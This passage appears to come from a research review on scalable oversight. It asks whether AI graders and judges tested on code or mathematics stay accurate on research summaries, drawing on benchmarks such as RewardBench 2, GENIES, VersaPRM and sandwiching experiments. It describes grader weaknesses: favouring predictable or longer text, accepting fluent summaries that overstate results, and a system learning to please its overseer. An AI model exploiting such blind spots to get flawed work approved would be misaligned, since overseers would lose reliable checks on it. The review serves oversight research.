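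Still, that narrow group resembles the few strong graders a company usually has to choose among. Liu and colleagues found that across 31 open reward models, scores on the original RewardBench, an older benchmark with easier comparisons, rose along with scores on newer benchmarks overall. But between about 80% and 90% or more, a higher RewardBench score again did not reliably mean better results elsewhere. They add that 16 of the top 20 models on RewardBench share a base model or have very similar training data, so the top 20 amount to far fewer than 20 independent cases.

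### Mathematics against staying on topic

RewardBench 2 itself allows a comparison that does not rely on votes. It has 1,865 prompts in six domains, and in most domains the evaluator must pick the one good answer out of four, so guessing earns 25%. The Math domain uses 183 questions that Malik and colleagues checked by hand. The Focus domain has 495 ordinary requests for writing or an explanation, and tests whether the evaluator can tell which response answers the request. The wrong answers are responses to versions of the request that a language model has slightly rewritten. For example, one user asked for the reasons for and against using the atomic bomb in 1945, and the wrong answers discuss how the bombings affected international relations, the environment and American public opinion.

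Malik and colleagues list scores for 21 leading evaluators. The Math and Focus scores correlate at about −0.5, so evaluators that are better at mathematics tend to be worse at noticing that an answer is off topic. If that held in general, the company would choose the wrong grader by using a canary set made of mathematics.

Two evaluators produce nearly all of the correlation between Math and Focus scores. Gemini 2.5 Pro has the highest Math score on the list, 89.8%, and the lowest Focus score, 80.5%. Gemini 2.5 Flash is second-best on Math and second-worst on Focus. The correlation among the other 19 evaluators is about 0.1. Because 17 of the 21 evaluators score at least 90% on Focus, a few low scores determine the result, and a subtler relationship would be hard to detect.

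The list also mixes two kinds of evaluator. The six LLM judges average 78% on Math and 89% on Focus, while the fifteen trained reward models average 69% and 94%. A judge that can write out its working has an advantage on mathematics problems. Malik and colleagues also report that LLM judges asked to rate answers from 1 to 10 often gave several answers the same rating, which earns only partial credit. This may explain some of the lower Focus scores, though Malik and colleagues also tried asking each judge to pick the best of the four answers and reported whichever method did better. Because the judges score higher on Math but lower on Focus, combining the two groups lowers the correlation, which is about 0.3 among the reward models alone.

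Selection also affects the correlation. The list includes only top evaluators by average score over six domains, and the lowest average among them is 72.5%. An evaluator that is weak at mathematics makes the list only if it does well elsewhere, while one that is excellent at mathematics can make it with a poor Focus score. Evaluators that are weak at both are missing. So the two skills can appear unrelated or negatively correlated on the list even if they are positively correlated among all evaluators.

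Suppose that scores in the six domains follow bell curves with equal spread, that every pair of domains correlates at 0.5 across all evaluators, and that a list keeps the top fifth by average. Selection then lowers the correlation between any two domains within the list to about 0.1. The correlation among the 19 evaluators left after excluding the Geminis is roughly the same, so it is compatible with a correlation of 0.5 in the wider pool. Selection can't explain the −0.5, however, because even if the domains were uncorrelated across all evaluators, the same rule would lower the correlation only to about −0.15.

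Malik and colleagues tested a wider pool of 113 reward models by having each choose the best of 16 answers to questions from seven other tests, then measuring how good the chosen answers were. The average RewardBench 2 score correlated with the results at 0.87. Math scores predicted performance on mathematics and programming especially well, while Focus scores predicted results on the seven tests less well. Mathematics and code correlated at only 0.1 in PPE, but the 113 models range much more widely in ability than Frick and colleagues' fifteen, and that alone would raise the correlation. Mathematics scores would help someone choosing a grader from the whole market rule out the poor candidates, but would be much less help in choosing among the last few.

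### When one evaluator changes

The same publications include a few cases relevant to alarms, which concern a single overseer. In these cases, someone changed one evaluator and scored it before and after.

The LLM judges in PPE are the simplest case, because only their instructions differ. Claude 3.5 Sonnet picks the right answer on 86% of the mathematics pairs with the instructions from Arena-Hard, but on 63% with those from AlpacaEval. Its agreement with voters barely changes, from 67.3% to 65.3%. A company that used mathematics to monitor this judge would see a 23-point drop after the switch, although agreement with voters fell by only 2 points. The same switch lowers GPT-4o mini's accuracy on mathematics by 17 points and its agreement with voters by 4.

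RewardBench 2 has the opposite and more worrying case. Malik and colleagues trained reward models from five different base models, once on a collection of preference labels called Skywork and once on another called Tulu. These are the scores, in per cent:

| Base model | Math, Skywork labels | Math, Tulu labels | Focus, Skywork labels | Focus, Tulu labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 8B SFT | 60.7 | 62.3 | 93.7 | 71.3 |
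| Tulu 8B DPO | 57.9 | 63.4 | 89.3 | 72.3 |
| Tulu 8B RL | 57.9 | 61.7 | 86.3 | 72.5 |
| Qwen 7B Instruct | 71.6 | 64.5 | 83.4 | 76.0 |
| Llama 8B Instruct | 66.7 | 63.9 | 92.3 | 76.2 |

Training on Tulu labels instead of Skywork labels lowers the Focus score for every base model, by 15 points on average. The Math score rises for three base models and falls for two, with an average change close to zero. Each Math score is based on 183 questions and has a standard deviation of about 3.6 points from chance alone, so most of those changes may be noise. Checking only the Math scores would not have revealed that the graders had become much worse at spotting off-topic answers.

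Factuality, the domain that tests whether an evaluator notices false statements, instead improved by about 11 points on average. So there are trade-offs between domains, which the shared-skill model leaves out. Malik and colleagues conclude that different domains benefit from different training data, and that for mathematics the base model matters most. These are retrained models, and no system was being optimized against them, so the results don't show how an overseer's accuracy falls when a system learns to please it.

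Extra thinking time seems to improve judgments of code much more than judgments of some other work. Liu and colleagues report scores on JudgeBench, another benchmark of right and wrong answers, for o3-mini, an OpenAI model with adjustable reasoning effort. Going from low to high effort raised its accuracy from 83% to 100% on coding pairs and from 63% to 67.5% on knowledge questions. The coding set has only about 42 pairs, judging by the steps between scores, so the size of that gain is uncertain. But using the gain on code to predict the gain on knowledge questions would have given an estimate about 12 points too high.

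### What agreement with voters measures

Many of these correlations use preference votes as the second score. Frick and colleagues build the correctness half of PPE on the assumption that experts would always prefer a correct answer to an incorrect one, but they acknowledge that "correctness and human preference do not necessarily align" in their results. Liu and colleagues note that even where a question has a true answer, people may choose between responses by tone, style or level of detail.

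The length baseline, which picks the longer answer regardless of content, agrees with 59.8% of votes. That is a higher rate than five of the trained reward models achieve, including one with 340 billion parameters. It scores 46% on correctness and only 31% on programs, because the longer of two programs is usually the faulty one. Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B, whose developers used training data meant to remove biases, scores 64% on correctness but falls less than a point below the length baseline on votes. It may be a poor judge of what users want, or it may be a better judge than its preference score suggests, if voters rewarded length and it did not. The votes alone are not enough to tell which.

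Random and systematic errors in the votes affect the comparison differently. Suppose voters pick the better answer 70% of the time and their mistakes are random. A grader that is right 90% of the time will then agree with 66% of votes, and one that is right 70% of the time will agree with 58%. The graders keep their order, but the gap between them shrinks from 20 points to 8, and 66% greatly understates the better grader's accuracy. This would fit the scores in PPE, where even a panel of several LLM judges agrees with only about 69% of votes. If the mistakes are systematic, such as a preference for longer answers, the order itself can change, because a grader scores higher by making the same mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues worry about this case, in which a high correlation between correctness and preference scores would be weak evidence that accuracy on checkable answers carries over to uncheckable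 ones.

Of the 16,038 preference pairs, 2,564 begin with a mathematics prompt and others ask for code, so they are not all judgement tasks. Some of the correlation with correctness therefore comes from the same kind of question appearing in both measures, which would make it higher than the correlation between judging programs and judging research summaries.

RewardBench 2's Focus domain does not rely on voters, but its wrong answers were deliberately made to answer a different question, and Malik and colleagues checked the method but not each item. An evaluator can therefore score well by checking whether an answer fits the request, without judging whether a well-written, on-topic answer reaches the wrong conclusion. The domain would not test whether an evaluator can catch the company's misleading summaries, because those would be on topic.

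To test the company's case, researchers would have to score the same evaluators on checkable tasks and on work that experts have judged. None of these three benchmarks includes scores on expert-judged work. Baig and colleagues had safety researchers compare research proposals, and those comparisons could be used to score evaluators. But there are so few pairs of proposals that chance alone gives each evaluator's score a standard deviation of about 5 points. That could account for much of the spread in current models' scores, so even a strong relation with accuracy on code would be hard to see.

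## Evaluators trained on code or mathematics and tested elsewhere

To test whether learning to judge one kind of work improves an evaluator's judgement of another, researchers can train it on code or mathematics alone and compare its accuracy on another subject with and without that training. Correlations across already trained evaluators can't show this. The experiments also help determine whether a decline on code can serve as a warning about other subjects. If learning to judge code better doesn't improve an evaluator's judgement of history, a decline on code is weak evidence of a decline on history.

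### From Python to American history

Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) ran an early and unusually broad experiment of this kind in *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*. They tuned LLaMA-30B, a language model much weaker than today's judges, as a reward model on pairs of responses to the same instruction, only one of which followed the instruction. They then tested it on pairs from a different dataset. They built 69 of these distribution shifts. In many of them the subject changes, for instance from cooking to mathematics. In others the problems become harder, or the responses switch from English to Spanish.

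They chose tasks that people can judge as analogies for tasks that people cannot. They argue that a tuning method that carries over well from easy mathematics to university mathematics is more likely to carry over to instructions whose results nobody can grade. The company uses the same reasoning when it tests its graders on summaries of finished studies.

A low score on the new dataset could mean that the tuning did not carry over, or that LLaMA-30B knows too little about the subject to do well however anyone tunes it. Clymer and colleagues separate these with a measure they call elicitation:

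elicitation = accuracy after tuning on the source ÷ accuracy after tuning on the target

The denominator is the best result from several methods, with the model tuned on up to 650 examples from the target itself or a cleaned version of it.

After tuning on Python problems, the model picked the right response to 84% of questions about US history. Its elicitation, meaning this accuracy as a share of what it reaches when tuned on history directly, was 87%, implying that direct tuning gives about 97%. (A caption elsewhere in the paper gives the accuracy as 90%.) A coin flip would have an elicitation of about 52% here, but 87% is still a strong result for a model that learned to judge from code. Tuning on ordinary Python gave 96% elicitation on programs in an altered version of the language.

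Clymer and colleagues then tested whether the models had learned to judge if a response follows its instruction, or something that usually goes along with that. In one dataset, the prompt gives an instruction and mentions a reward for disobeying it. In a simplified example, the instruction is to name an animal that barks without using capital letters, and the prompt adds that an answer in capitals would earn $100. An evaluator that had learned to judge instruction-following would score the lower-case answer higher.

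The paper describes a reward model tuned on everyday requests and exam questions as preferring blatantly disobedient responses in this test. Its detailed results are milder. They put that model's accuracy at about 50%, so it chose the disobedient response about half the time. Models tuned on mathematics or code had similar trouble on several tests of this kind:

| Tuned on | Tested on | Accuracy | Accuracy if tuned on the test's own subject |
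|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Instructions with a reward for disobeying | 46% | 92% |
| Mathematics | Questions about personality traits | 65% | 100% |
| Code | Questions that invite common misconceptions | 59% | 94% |
| Code | Science questions that ask for a wrong answer | 42% | 95% |

The last column rules out lack of ability, because the same model could do all four tasks after tuning on a few hundred relevant examples. A company that had scored the code-tuned model only on US history would have had no warning of the 42%.

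### Predictable text

Clymer and colleagues compared their tuned models with a rule that requires no tuning, which picks the response with the lower perplexity, meaning the one that is more predictable according to a language model. Across the 69 shifts, the tuned models' performance had a correlation of 0.7 with the rule's. The tuned models also agreed with the rule more often than with the correct answer, choosing the rule's response in 70% of the test examples and the correct one in 66%.

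More predictable answers are often better, because there are many ways to get an answer wrong and few ways to get it right, so any particular wrong answer tends to be less common in the text a language model learned from. On the shifts that change subject, difficulty or language, choosing the more predictable answer beat guessing by 24% of the accuracy that the model could reach with tuning on the target dataset. Tuning on the source dataset added only another 7%. Much of the apparent transfer was therefore available before any tuning.

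Transfer from Python to history worked better than the average suggests. The paper's figures imply that the rule alone scores about 66% on the history questions, so tuning on code added about 18 points. In the table, the models tuned on code beat the rule by 18 points on misconceptions and by 24 on requests for wrong answers, where the rule scores 18%. The training helped, but not enough. On personality questions, the model tuned on mathematics did worse than the rule, scoring 65% against 87%.

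Nobody knows exactly why the tuned models and the rule make the same mistakes. The models may have learned to use predictability as a cue because it usually identified the better response in the source data. If so, a model's mistakes should match the rule's more closely when the cue was more reliable in its source data. Clymer and colleagues found only a weak relation of this kind, a correlation of 0.2. They also tuned models on data where the better response was usually the less predictable one. If those models had learned the cue, they should have come to favor improbable text, but they did not. Clymer and colleagues suggest instead that tuning brings out whichever features were common in the original training text, such as a helpful and agreeable manner, but they call their evidence for this weak.

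Either way, good transfer can mislead the company. Suppose its grader relies partly on how ordinary an answer looks. Working programs resemble the working programs in its training data, so it does well on the canary set. It also correctly marks down clumsy or confused summaries, but it accepts a fluent summary that overstates a result in the usual language of research papers. Testing on more subjects would not reveal this unless the better answer looked less ordinary in some of the test items.

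A few examples from the new domain sometimes made a large difference. When Clymer and colleagues replaced 6 of the 650 tuning examples with examples from a test of flattery, where agreeing with the user is the wrong choice, accuracy rose sharply. In another shift, the better response was always shorter in the source data and always longer in the target, and the model kept choosing short responses even when a tenth of its tuning data came from the target. A handful of summaries marked by experts might therefore help the company more than thousands of extra programs, but it would have to test that on its own grader.

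### Accuracy at home and accuracy away

GENIES also compares tuning methods, which tests whether their ranking on familiar data holds on unfamiliar data. Standard fine-tuning, which adjusts the model's weights, reached 94% when Clymer and colleagues tuned and tested it on the same dataset. Mass mean shift, which reached 86%, leaves the weights unchanged. It finds the direction in the model's internal activity that separates good responses from bad ones, and scores new responses along it. On the 15 hardest shifts, however, its average gain over the predictable-text rule was 12% of the model's capability, against 4% for fine-tuning. The most any method could have gained was 48%.

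The method that scored better on familiar data scored worse on new data. Among the methods that read the model's internal activity, though, accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar data was almost perfectly correlated. Miller and colleagues found a similar pattern in image classifiers, where the line relating the two accuracies was different for pretrained models and models trained from scratch. Accuracy on familiar data seems more useful for comparing evaluators of the same kind than for comparing different kinds. Even mass mean shift was close to chance or worse on 6 of the 15 shifts.

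Few of the 69 shifts go from a checkable task to anything like a judgement task. One of these few goes from mathematics to Change My View, a Reddit forum where people try to change a poster's mind. The evaluator has to pick which of two comments won more upvotes. The mathematics-tuned model's accuracy was somewhere between 50% and about 59%, according to the paper's figures. But upvotes are a poor answer key. An undergraduate who checked samples from seven of the datasets agreed with only 14 of 23 labels here, and with almost all the labels in the other six. The model's low accuracy could mean that its ability to evaluate mathematics did not carry over, or that hardly anyone can predict upvotes.

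### Mathematics graders in law and history

Process reward models score each step of a solution. Most are trained on mathematics, but spotting an unsupported step seems like a general skill, so they might transfer to other subjects. *VersaPRM* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested several of these models on MMLU-Pro, a set of college-level multiple-choice questions in 14 subjects. A small language model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, wrote many solutions to each of about 150 questions per subject.

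The simplest way to combine 16 solutions is a majority vote on the answer. Zeng and colleagues compared this with a vote that weights each solution by the score of its weakest step. If seven solutions arrive at answer A, five at answer B, and the rest at various other answers, A wins the majority vote. But if the process reward model scores the weakest step at 0.4 in each solution for A and 0.9 in each solution for B, B wins the weighted vote by 4.5 to 2.8. The better the model is at finding bad steps, the more the weighted vote should improve on the majority vote.

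These are the gains, in percentage points, for two models trained on mathematics:

| Subject | Plain vote | Gain with Qwen2.5-Math-PRM | Gain with Math-Shepherd |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 62.4% | +4.80 | +1.73 |
| Physics | 58.5% | +2.94 | +3.34 |
| Chemistry | 58.7% | +2.00 | +1.46 |
| Philosophy | 44.8% | +0.34 | −0.13 |
| Law | 35.9% | +0.35 | +1.31 |
| History | 49.2% | +0.20 | +0.67 |

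A gain of 0.35 percentage points on roughly 145 law questions is about half a question, or effectively no gain. Much of the benefit remains in physics and chemistry, where solutions involve calculation. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM is clearly better than Math-Shepherd in mathematics. Math-Shepherd does slightly better in law and history, but the differences there are too small to mean much.

In law, the 16 solutions contained a right answer often enough to allow a larger gain than the mathematics model made, as Zeng and colleagues' own model, VersaPRM, shows. They took a model trained on mathematics and trained it further on solutions from all 14 subjects. In law, VersaPRM improved on the plain vote by 7.9%, compared with 1.3% for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM. That 1.3% is higher than the mathematics model's gain in the table above, but it is still only about a sixth of VersaPRM's.

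Two follow-up experiments on VersaPRM are more informative about transfer than the headline result. The first compared a copy trained only on the mathematics questions from MMLU-Pro with one trained on an equally large random mixture of subjects. If the benefit came from getting used to the format of the questions, the two copies should have done equally well, but the one trained on the mixture did better outside mathematics and slightly better within it. The second experiment used all the subjects but started from an ordinary language model with no earlier training as a mathematics grader. The resulting model was worse than VersaPRM in mathematics and about as good in the other subjects, so training on mathematics first added nothing noticeable there.

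All 14 subjects have answer keys, and Zeng and colleagues used them to make the training data. The company could train its grader on law and history this way, but not on research summaries, because it has no answer key for them.

### What the labeller needed

Zeng and colleagues trained VersaPRM on 84,098 solutions with a judgement on every step. A larger language model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, supplied the judgements by looking for the first bad step in each solution. Its instructions defined good, acceptable and bad steps and included the correct answer. To check the judgements, the team drew 30 questions and examined three solutions to each, one that the model had marked correct and two that it had marked flawed. They agreed with the model on 83% of the solutions it had marked correct and 70% of those it had marked flawed.

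They then removed both the definitions and the correct answer and ran the labeller again. Agreement fell from 70% to 62% on the solutions originally marked flawed, and from 83% to 7% on those originally marked correct. With two possible verdicts, 7% is far worse than guessing. Since the team had judged 25 of those 30 solutions to be sound, the labeller must have marked nearly all of them as flawed. An overseer like this would rarely approve flawed work, but its verdicts would be almost useless because it would reject good work too.

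The test can't show whether removing the definitions or removing the correct answer hurt performance more, which is the important question for the company. If the definitions mattered most, the company can write equally careful ones for summaries. If the correct answer mattered most, it can't supply one, and a grader's high score on the canary set, where it had the answer, would be weak evidence of how well it grades summaries. Experiments that change only the reference answer test this more directly. The sample is also small, and the labeller is an older model, so a current model's performance might drop less.

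### When the best design changes with the subject

Developers adopted step-by-step grading largely on evidence from mathematics. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling*, tested whether that choice holds up. They compared four types of evaluator, which scored either each step or only the whole solution, and either output a number directly or wrote out their reasoning before giving a verdict. They trained and tested all four on mathematics, then did the same with the 14 subjects of MMLU-Pro.

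In mathematics, the results agreed with earlier work. Among the evaluators that output a number, scoring steps beat scoring whole solutions, and writing out the reasoning helped. Across the 14 subjects, scoring steps gave no advantage to evaluators that output a number, and evaluators that wrote out their reasoning did worse when they scored steps. The most dependable design wrote out its reasoning and judged the solution as a whole, but mathematics scores would have given a developer no reason to prefer it.

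Lee and colleagues give two reasons. The first is that harder questions in varied subjects produce longer solutions, and a step-by-step grader's mistakes accumulate. If a grader wrongly rejects 2% of sound steps, and one rejection is enough to reject a solution, it accepts a sound 10-step solution 82% of the time and a sound 40-step solution only 45% of the time. Such graders also penalise a solution that makes an early mistake and then corrects it. The second reason is that the step labels outside mathematics came from a language model, as VersaPRM's did, and contained more errors than the human labels available for mathematics. When Lee and colleagues added errors to the mathematics labels, the step-scoring evaluator that outputs a number performed much worse, while the one that reasons about the whole solution was robust.

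Unlike GENIES, this experiment retrained the evaluators for each setting, so it tests how designs rank rather than whether one trained evaluator keeps its skill across settings. Noisy labels would be a worse problem for judgement tasks than for law or history questions, which have a correct option.

### Transfer between checkable subjects

Skill carries over much better between subjects that resemble each other. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *From Mathematical Reasoning to Code*, trained one process reward model on mathematics and another on code. For each programming problem, a language model wrote eight solutions and the reward model chose one. The table gives the percentage of problems solved:

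| Programming test | Majority vote | Chosen by mathematics-trained model | Chosen by code-trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ | 81.5 | 86.0 | 84.2 |
| MBPP+ | 73.7 | 77.3 | 78.6 |
| LiveCodeBench | 15.6 | 22.6 | 18.7 |
| BigCodeBench | 50.7 | 54.2 | 52.3 |

The model trained to grade mathematics judged programs better than the model trained on code on three of the four tests. One reason may be label quality, since humans labelled part of the mathematics data, while a language model labelled all the code. Both reward models also began as general language models trained on a great deal of code, so the mathematics training did not have to teach programming. It may have taught the model to check each step, which it could then do for programs too. That would fit Zeng and colleagues' finding that VersaPRM did worse when built on a model specialised in mathematics, which they attributed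 to that model's weaker general knowledge.

*ReCode* found transfer in the other direction, using a reward model that scores the reasoning behind programs to train a different model on mathematics problems.

 The mathematics scores in *ReCode* (2025) came out 7.4% higher, in relative terms, than with the same training minus the reward model.

These results are compatible with Frick and colleagues' benchmark, even though accuracy on mathematics and accuracy on programs correlated at only about 0.1 across evaluators there. Training on mathematics can make an evaluator better at judging code than it was before, while it still ranks above some evaluators and below others for unrelated reasons. For the company, the training results suggest that an evaluator trained on one checkable subject will probably be useful in a neighbouring one. They do not help the company choose among several evaluators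 that have all had such training.

Evaluators trained on logic and planning puzzles also show some transfer. In *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models*, Chi and Wang (2026) generated training data with a symbolic prover, a program that checks whether a conclusion follows from given premises. They started with a valid chain of reasoning, inserted an error at a chosen step, recomputed everything after it as if the error were true, and translated the chain into ordinary language. Nobody has to label the altered step, because the prover confirms that it doesn't follow.

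Training on this data helped an evaluator pick the best of eight answers to logic questions. The average score rose from 0.528 to 0.591 with one base model and from 0.567 to 0.615 with another. A publicly available version of the second model, adapted to mathematics by its developers, scored almost as high, at 0.610. Transfer to mathematics was weaker. Chi and Wang measured it with F1, which is high only if the evaluator both finds errors and rarely flags sound solutions. After 20,000 training examples, F1 rose from 4.1 to 19.2 out of 100. They call this a weak but nontrivial signal, though an evaluator with that score would be of little practical use.

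*Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026) found that adding problems in PDDL, a formal language for planning tasks, to the training data also improved the grading of mathematics. But graders trained on mathematics without the planning data did much worse on planning. A single correlation between two domains would not show this difference between the two directions.

### From easy problems to hard ones

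A company might also worry more about harder work in the same subject than about a new subject. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, studied this with MATH, a collection of competition problems graded from level 1 to 5. They trained reward models on human supervision of problems at levels 1 to 3, then used them to judge solutions to problems at levels 4 and 5. The labels in this setup are reliable but cover only easy problems, whereas in weak-to-strong training a weaker model supplies the labels.

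The reward models were still useful on the harder problems. A 34-billion-parameter model solved 52.5% of a 500-problem test set when a reward model chose among 1,024 solutions. A 7-billion-parameter model trained by reinforcement learning against a reward model solved 34.0%. Neither model had received human supervision on the hard problems. This is good evidence that evaluators can judge problems harder than those on which people supervised them, at least when the hard problems use the same notation and kinds of step as the easy ones.

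GENIES reports more mixed results. Tuning on easy visual puzzles gave 75% elicitation on much harder versions. But after tuning on easy programming problems, LLaMA-30B was slightly less accurate on hard ones than the predictable-text rule. The model may have been too weak a programmer to apply what it learned to hard problems, or it may have learned from the easy examples to look for obvious faults that the hard ones do not contain.

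For research summaries, the company would want an evaluator trained on short, simple papers to also work on long, contested ones. Nobody can measure directly whether it does. A level 5 mathematics problem is harder than a level 1 problem but has an equally definite answer, whereas experts may disagree about the correct summary of a contested paper.

### OpenAI's code critic

The favourable result closest to the company's situation comes from OpenAI's *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024). OpenAI trained a language model to write critiques of code, then trained it further on people's preferences between its critiques. On code with naturally occurring errors, people preferred the model's critiques to those of human reviewers 63% of the time.

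The team then ran the critic on ChatGPT training data that human reviewers had rated flawless. It found hundreds of errors, although most of the tasks did not involve code. So a model trained to find faults in programs also found them in other work.

This result is stronger evidence than a good score on history questions, because the critic improved on the human judgement that would otherwise have served as the standard. But the number of errors found doesn't establish the critic's accuracy, because it doesn't show how many errors the critic missed, and the paper reports that critics sometimes invent problems. A critic that objected to everything would also find hundreds of real errors, if people had enough time to sort through its objections. The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of training on code, since the underlying model had already learned from a wide range of text and may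 have been able to find many of the same errors before that training.

This suggests that the company could use the grader without estimating its level of accuracy. The grader could point out specific problems in a summary, and a person could check each one against the paper. Any problem the person confirms is real, however well the grader performs on programs. If the grader finds no problems, the summary's accuracy would be as uncertain as before.

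### Judges trained by reinforcement learning

Since 2025, developers have trained LLM judges by reinforcement learning on comparisons with a known answer. The judge writes out its reasoning, names the better of two responses, and earns a reward if it is right. *J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used 22,000 pairs. In 5,000 of them, the question came from MATH and the worse response had the wrong answer. The other 17,000 began with ordinary chatbot requests, and a language model wrote the worse response by answering a distorted version of the request, as in RewardBench 2's Focus domain. The comparison then has a definite right answer even when the request is open-ended.

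Whitehouse and colleagues scored their judges on both halves of Frick and colleagues' benchmark: picking the correct answer, and agreeing with the votes of Chatbot Arena's users. They also scored the base models and versions that had instead learned from the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model. The figures are percentages:

| Judge | Correct answers picked | Agreement with votes |
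|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, no further training | 54.7 | 56.4 |
| Llama 8B trained on R1's reasoning | 58.4 | 59.4 |
| J1, 8B | 59.2 | 60.3 |
| Llama 70B, no further training | 65.7 | 65.9 |
| Llama 70B trained on R1's reasoning | 71.1 | 66.1 |
| J1, 70B | 72.9 | 66.3 |

In the small model, correctness rose by 4.5 points and agreement with votes by 3.9. In the large model, correctness rose by 7.2 points and agreement by only 0.4, which is within the range of chance for about 10,000 votes. On mathematics alone, the large model's correctness rose from 73% to 86%. If the two scores had risen in the same ratio as in the small model, the large model's agreement with votes would have risen by about 6 points.

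Part of the explanation may be a ceiling on agreement with voters, since even the panel of LLM judges in that benchmark agreed with only slightly more of the votes. Voters may also reward qualities that better reasoning doesn't help a judge detect. Either way, the correctness score stops predicting agreement with voters at about the level where a company would be choosing its judges. Because the training data was mixed, it is impossible to tell how much of any gain came from mathematics.

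In an ablation in *Learning to Plan & Reason for Evaluation with Thinking-LLM-as-a-Judge*, Saha, Li and colleagues (2025) trained one judge on 2,500 mathematics prompts and another on 2,500 chatbot requests, then tested both on the original RewardBench. The judge trained on mathematics scored higher on reasoning (93.4% against 89.3%) but lower on hard conversations (79.8% against 82.9%) and safety (90.1% against 91.7%). These figures don't show how much either kind of training changed accuracy relative to the untrained judge.

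*Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes TIR-Judge, a group of judges that can run code while they deliberate. They were trained on about 26,000 comparisons of reasoning, code and safety, with no conversation. Four versions scored between 92% and 96% on RewardBench's reasoning pairs, 8 to 12 points above the small J1 judge's 84%. On hard conversations they scored between 75% and 80%, no better than J1, which was trained mostly on chatbot requests and scored 80%.

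Still, judges with no conversations listed in their training mix scored nearly as well as one trained mostly on conversations. This gives some support to the idea that skill learned on checkable comparisons carries over to other tasks, though the underlying models and the use of tools may explain part of the result. RewardBench is also a fairly easy test of conversation, so a good score on it is weak evidence that a judge can evaluate research summaries well.

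## Oversight methods run on several kinds of task

A company that can't train a better grader can still change how its graders work. It could use an oversight method such as giving human reviewers an AI assistant, having two models argue about a summary in front of a judge, or training a strong model on a weaker grader's verdicts. The company can measure how much each method helps on programs, and it would like to know whether the method helps as much on summaries, or at least whether the method that does best on programs also does best on summaries.

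### People helped by an unreliable assistant

In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) ran the first sandwiching experiment, following a proposal by the researcher Ajeya Cotra. Scalable oversight means supervising AI systems that may know more than their overseers. The overseers in this experiment were people without specialist knowledge, and the method was to let them question a chat assistant that often made mistakes.

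The team used two multiple-choice tests with four options per question. MMLU consists of exam questions from high-school to professional level. QuALITY asks about a story of roughly 5,000 words, and participants had five minutes per question, too little time to read the story. Five people took each test, answering 100 questions with the assistant and then 100 different ones without it. In each group, one person did far better unaided than the others and also beat the assistant, so the team left those two people out of the results. Sandwiching requires this exclusion, but it also makes it harder to notice people whom the assistant doesn't help.

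| Accuracy (%) | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| Participants alone | 57.2 | 48.6 |
| Assistant alone, with the best prompting | 65.6 | 66.9 |
| Participants with the assistant | 75.4 | 76.8 |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0 | 93.5 |

The order is the same on both tests. The assistant added 18 points on MMLU and 28 on QuALITY, so the first gain would have been a poor estimate of the second. But unaided participants were also further behind experts on QuALITY. The assistant closed 55% of the gap on MMLU and 63% on QuALITY, which is fairly close for two tests with four people each.

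The team measured calibration error, the average gap between how confident participants said they were and how often they were right. With the assistant's help, it doubled on MMLU, from 6 points to 12, but fell on QuALITY, from 17 to 7. If the company's reviewers sent an expert only the summaries they felt unsure about, the safety of that policy would depend on their calibration, which could be different on summaries than on the questions used to test it.

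The experiment was also easier than real oversight in that participants learned the correct answer after each question and could see which ways of questioning the assistant worked. This probably taught them little about the questions themselves, since their accuracy rose by only 0.7% on average between the first and second halves. They reported that the assistant was more helpful with questions of fact than with questions of interpretation, where it tended to invent things or make too much of weak hints in the story. This is only an impression from their notes, but it may matter for oversight, because judging whether a research summary draws the right conclusion is closer to interpretation.

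### Training a strong model on a weak one's labels

An overseer can also act as a teacher. In weak-to-strong generalisation, researchers train a strong model on a weaker model's labels and hope that the student becomes more accurate than its teacher. This can work if the strong model can already do the task and the labels only show it which task to do. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI tested this in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), using small models in place of human overseers and larger models from the GPT-4 family as students.

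They measured success by the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student's accuracy − weak teacher's accuracy) ÷ (ceiling − weak teacher's accuracy)

The ceiling is the accuracy of the same strong model after training on correct labels. Suppose a weak grader judges 60% of programs correctly, a strong model trained on its verdicts reaches 72%, and the same strong model trained on labels from running tests reaches 90%. Training on the weak grader's verdicts has gained 12 of a possible 30 points, so the performance gap recovered (PGR) is 0.4. A PGR of 0 means the strong model is no more accurate than the weak grader, and a PGR of 1 means the weak labels worked as well as correct ones.

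Burns and colleagues ran the same procedure on 22 language classification tasks, on chess puzzles where the model has to find the best move, and on the preference labels OpenAI used to train ChatGPT's reward models.

| Task | PGR from plain training on weak labels | What raised it |
|---|---|---|
| Language classification | Over 20% even with very weak teachers, often over 50% for the largest students | Rewarding the student for confidence in its own answers |
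| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest teachers, over 40% for some small gaps between teacher and student | Training a chain of models of increasing size |
| ChatGPT preference labels | Usually about 10%, almost never over 20% | First training the student on the responses without the labels |

The students nearly always beat their teachers, but the size of the effect varied several-fold across tasks. With the same teacher, larger students recovered more of the gap on language tasks but less of it on chess. A developer would therefore draw opposite conclusions from language tasks and chess about whether the method will still work on future models.

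Burns and colleagues say that no method for improving the results worked consistently in all three settings either. The confidence reward encourages the student to keep its own answer even when the teacher's differs. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, it raised the median PGR on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. The chain, in which each model labels the training data for the next, slightly larger one, helped on chess. In preliminary tests, it brought only small gains on language tasks and none on preference labels.

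They list the poor result on preference labels as an open question. Random errors in the test labels can't explain it. If a fifth of the test labels were wrong at random, the accuracies in the example above would fall from 60%, 72% and 90% to 56%, 63.2% and 74%, but the PGR would still be 0.4. Systematic errors could matter more. A strong model trained directly on people's preferences can learn their habits, such as a liking for longer answers, which raises the ceiling. A student that judged quality well but never learned those habits would have a low PGR.

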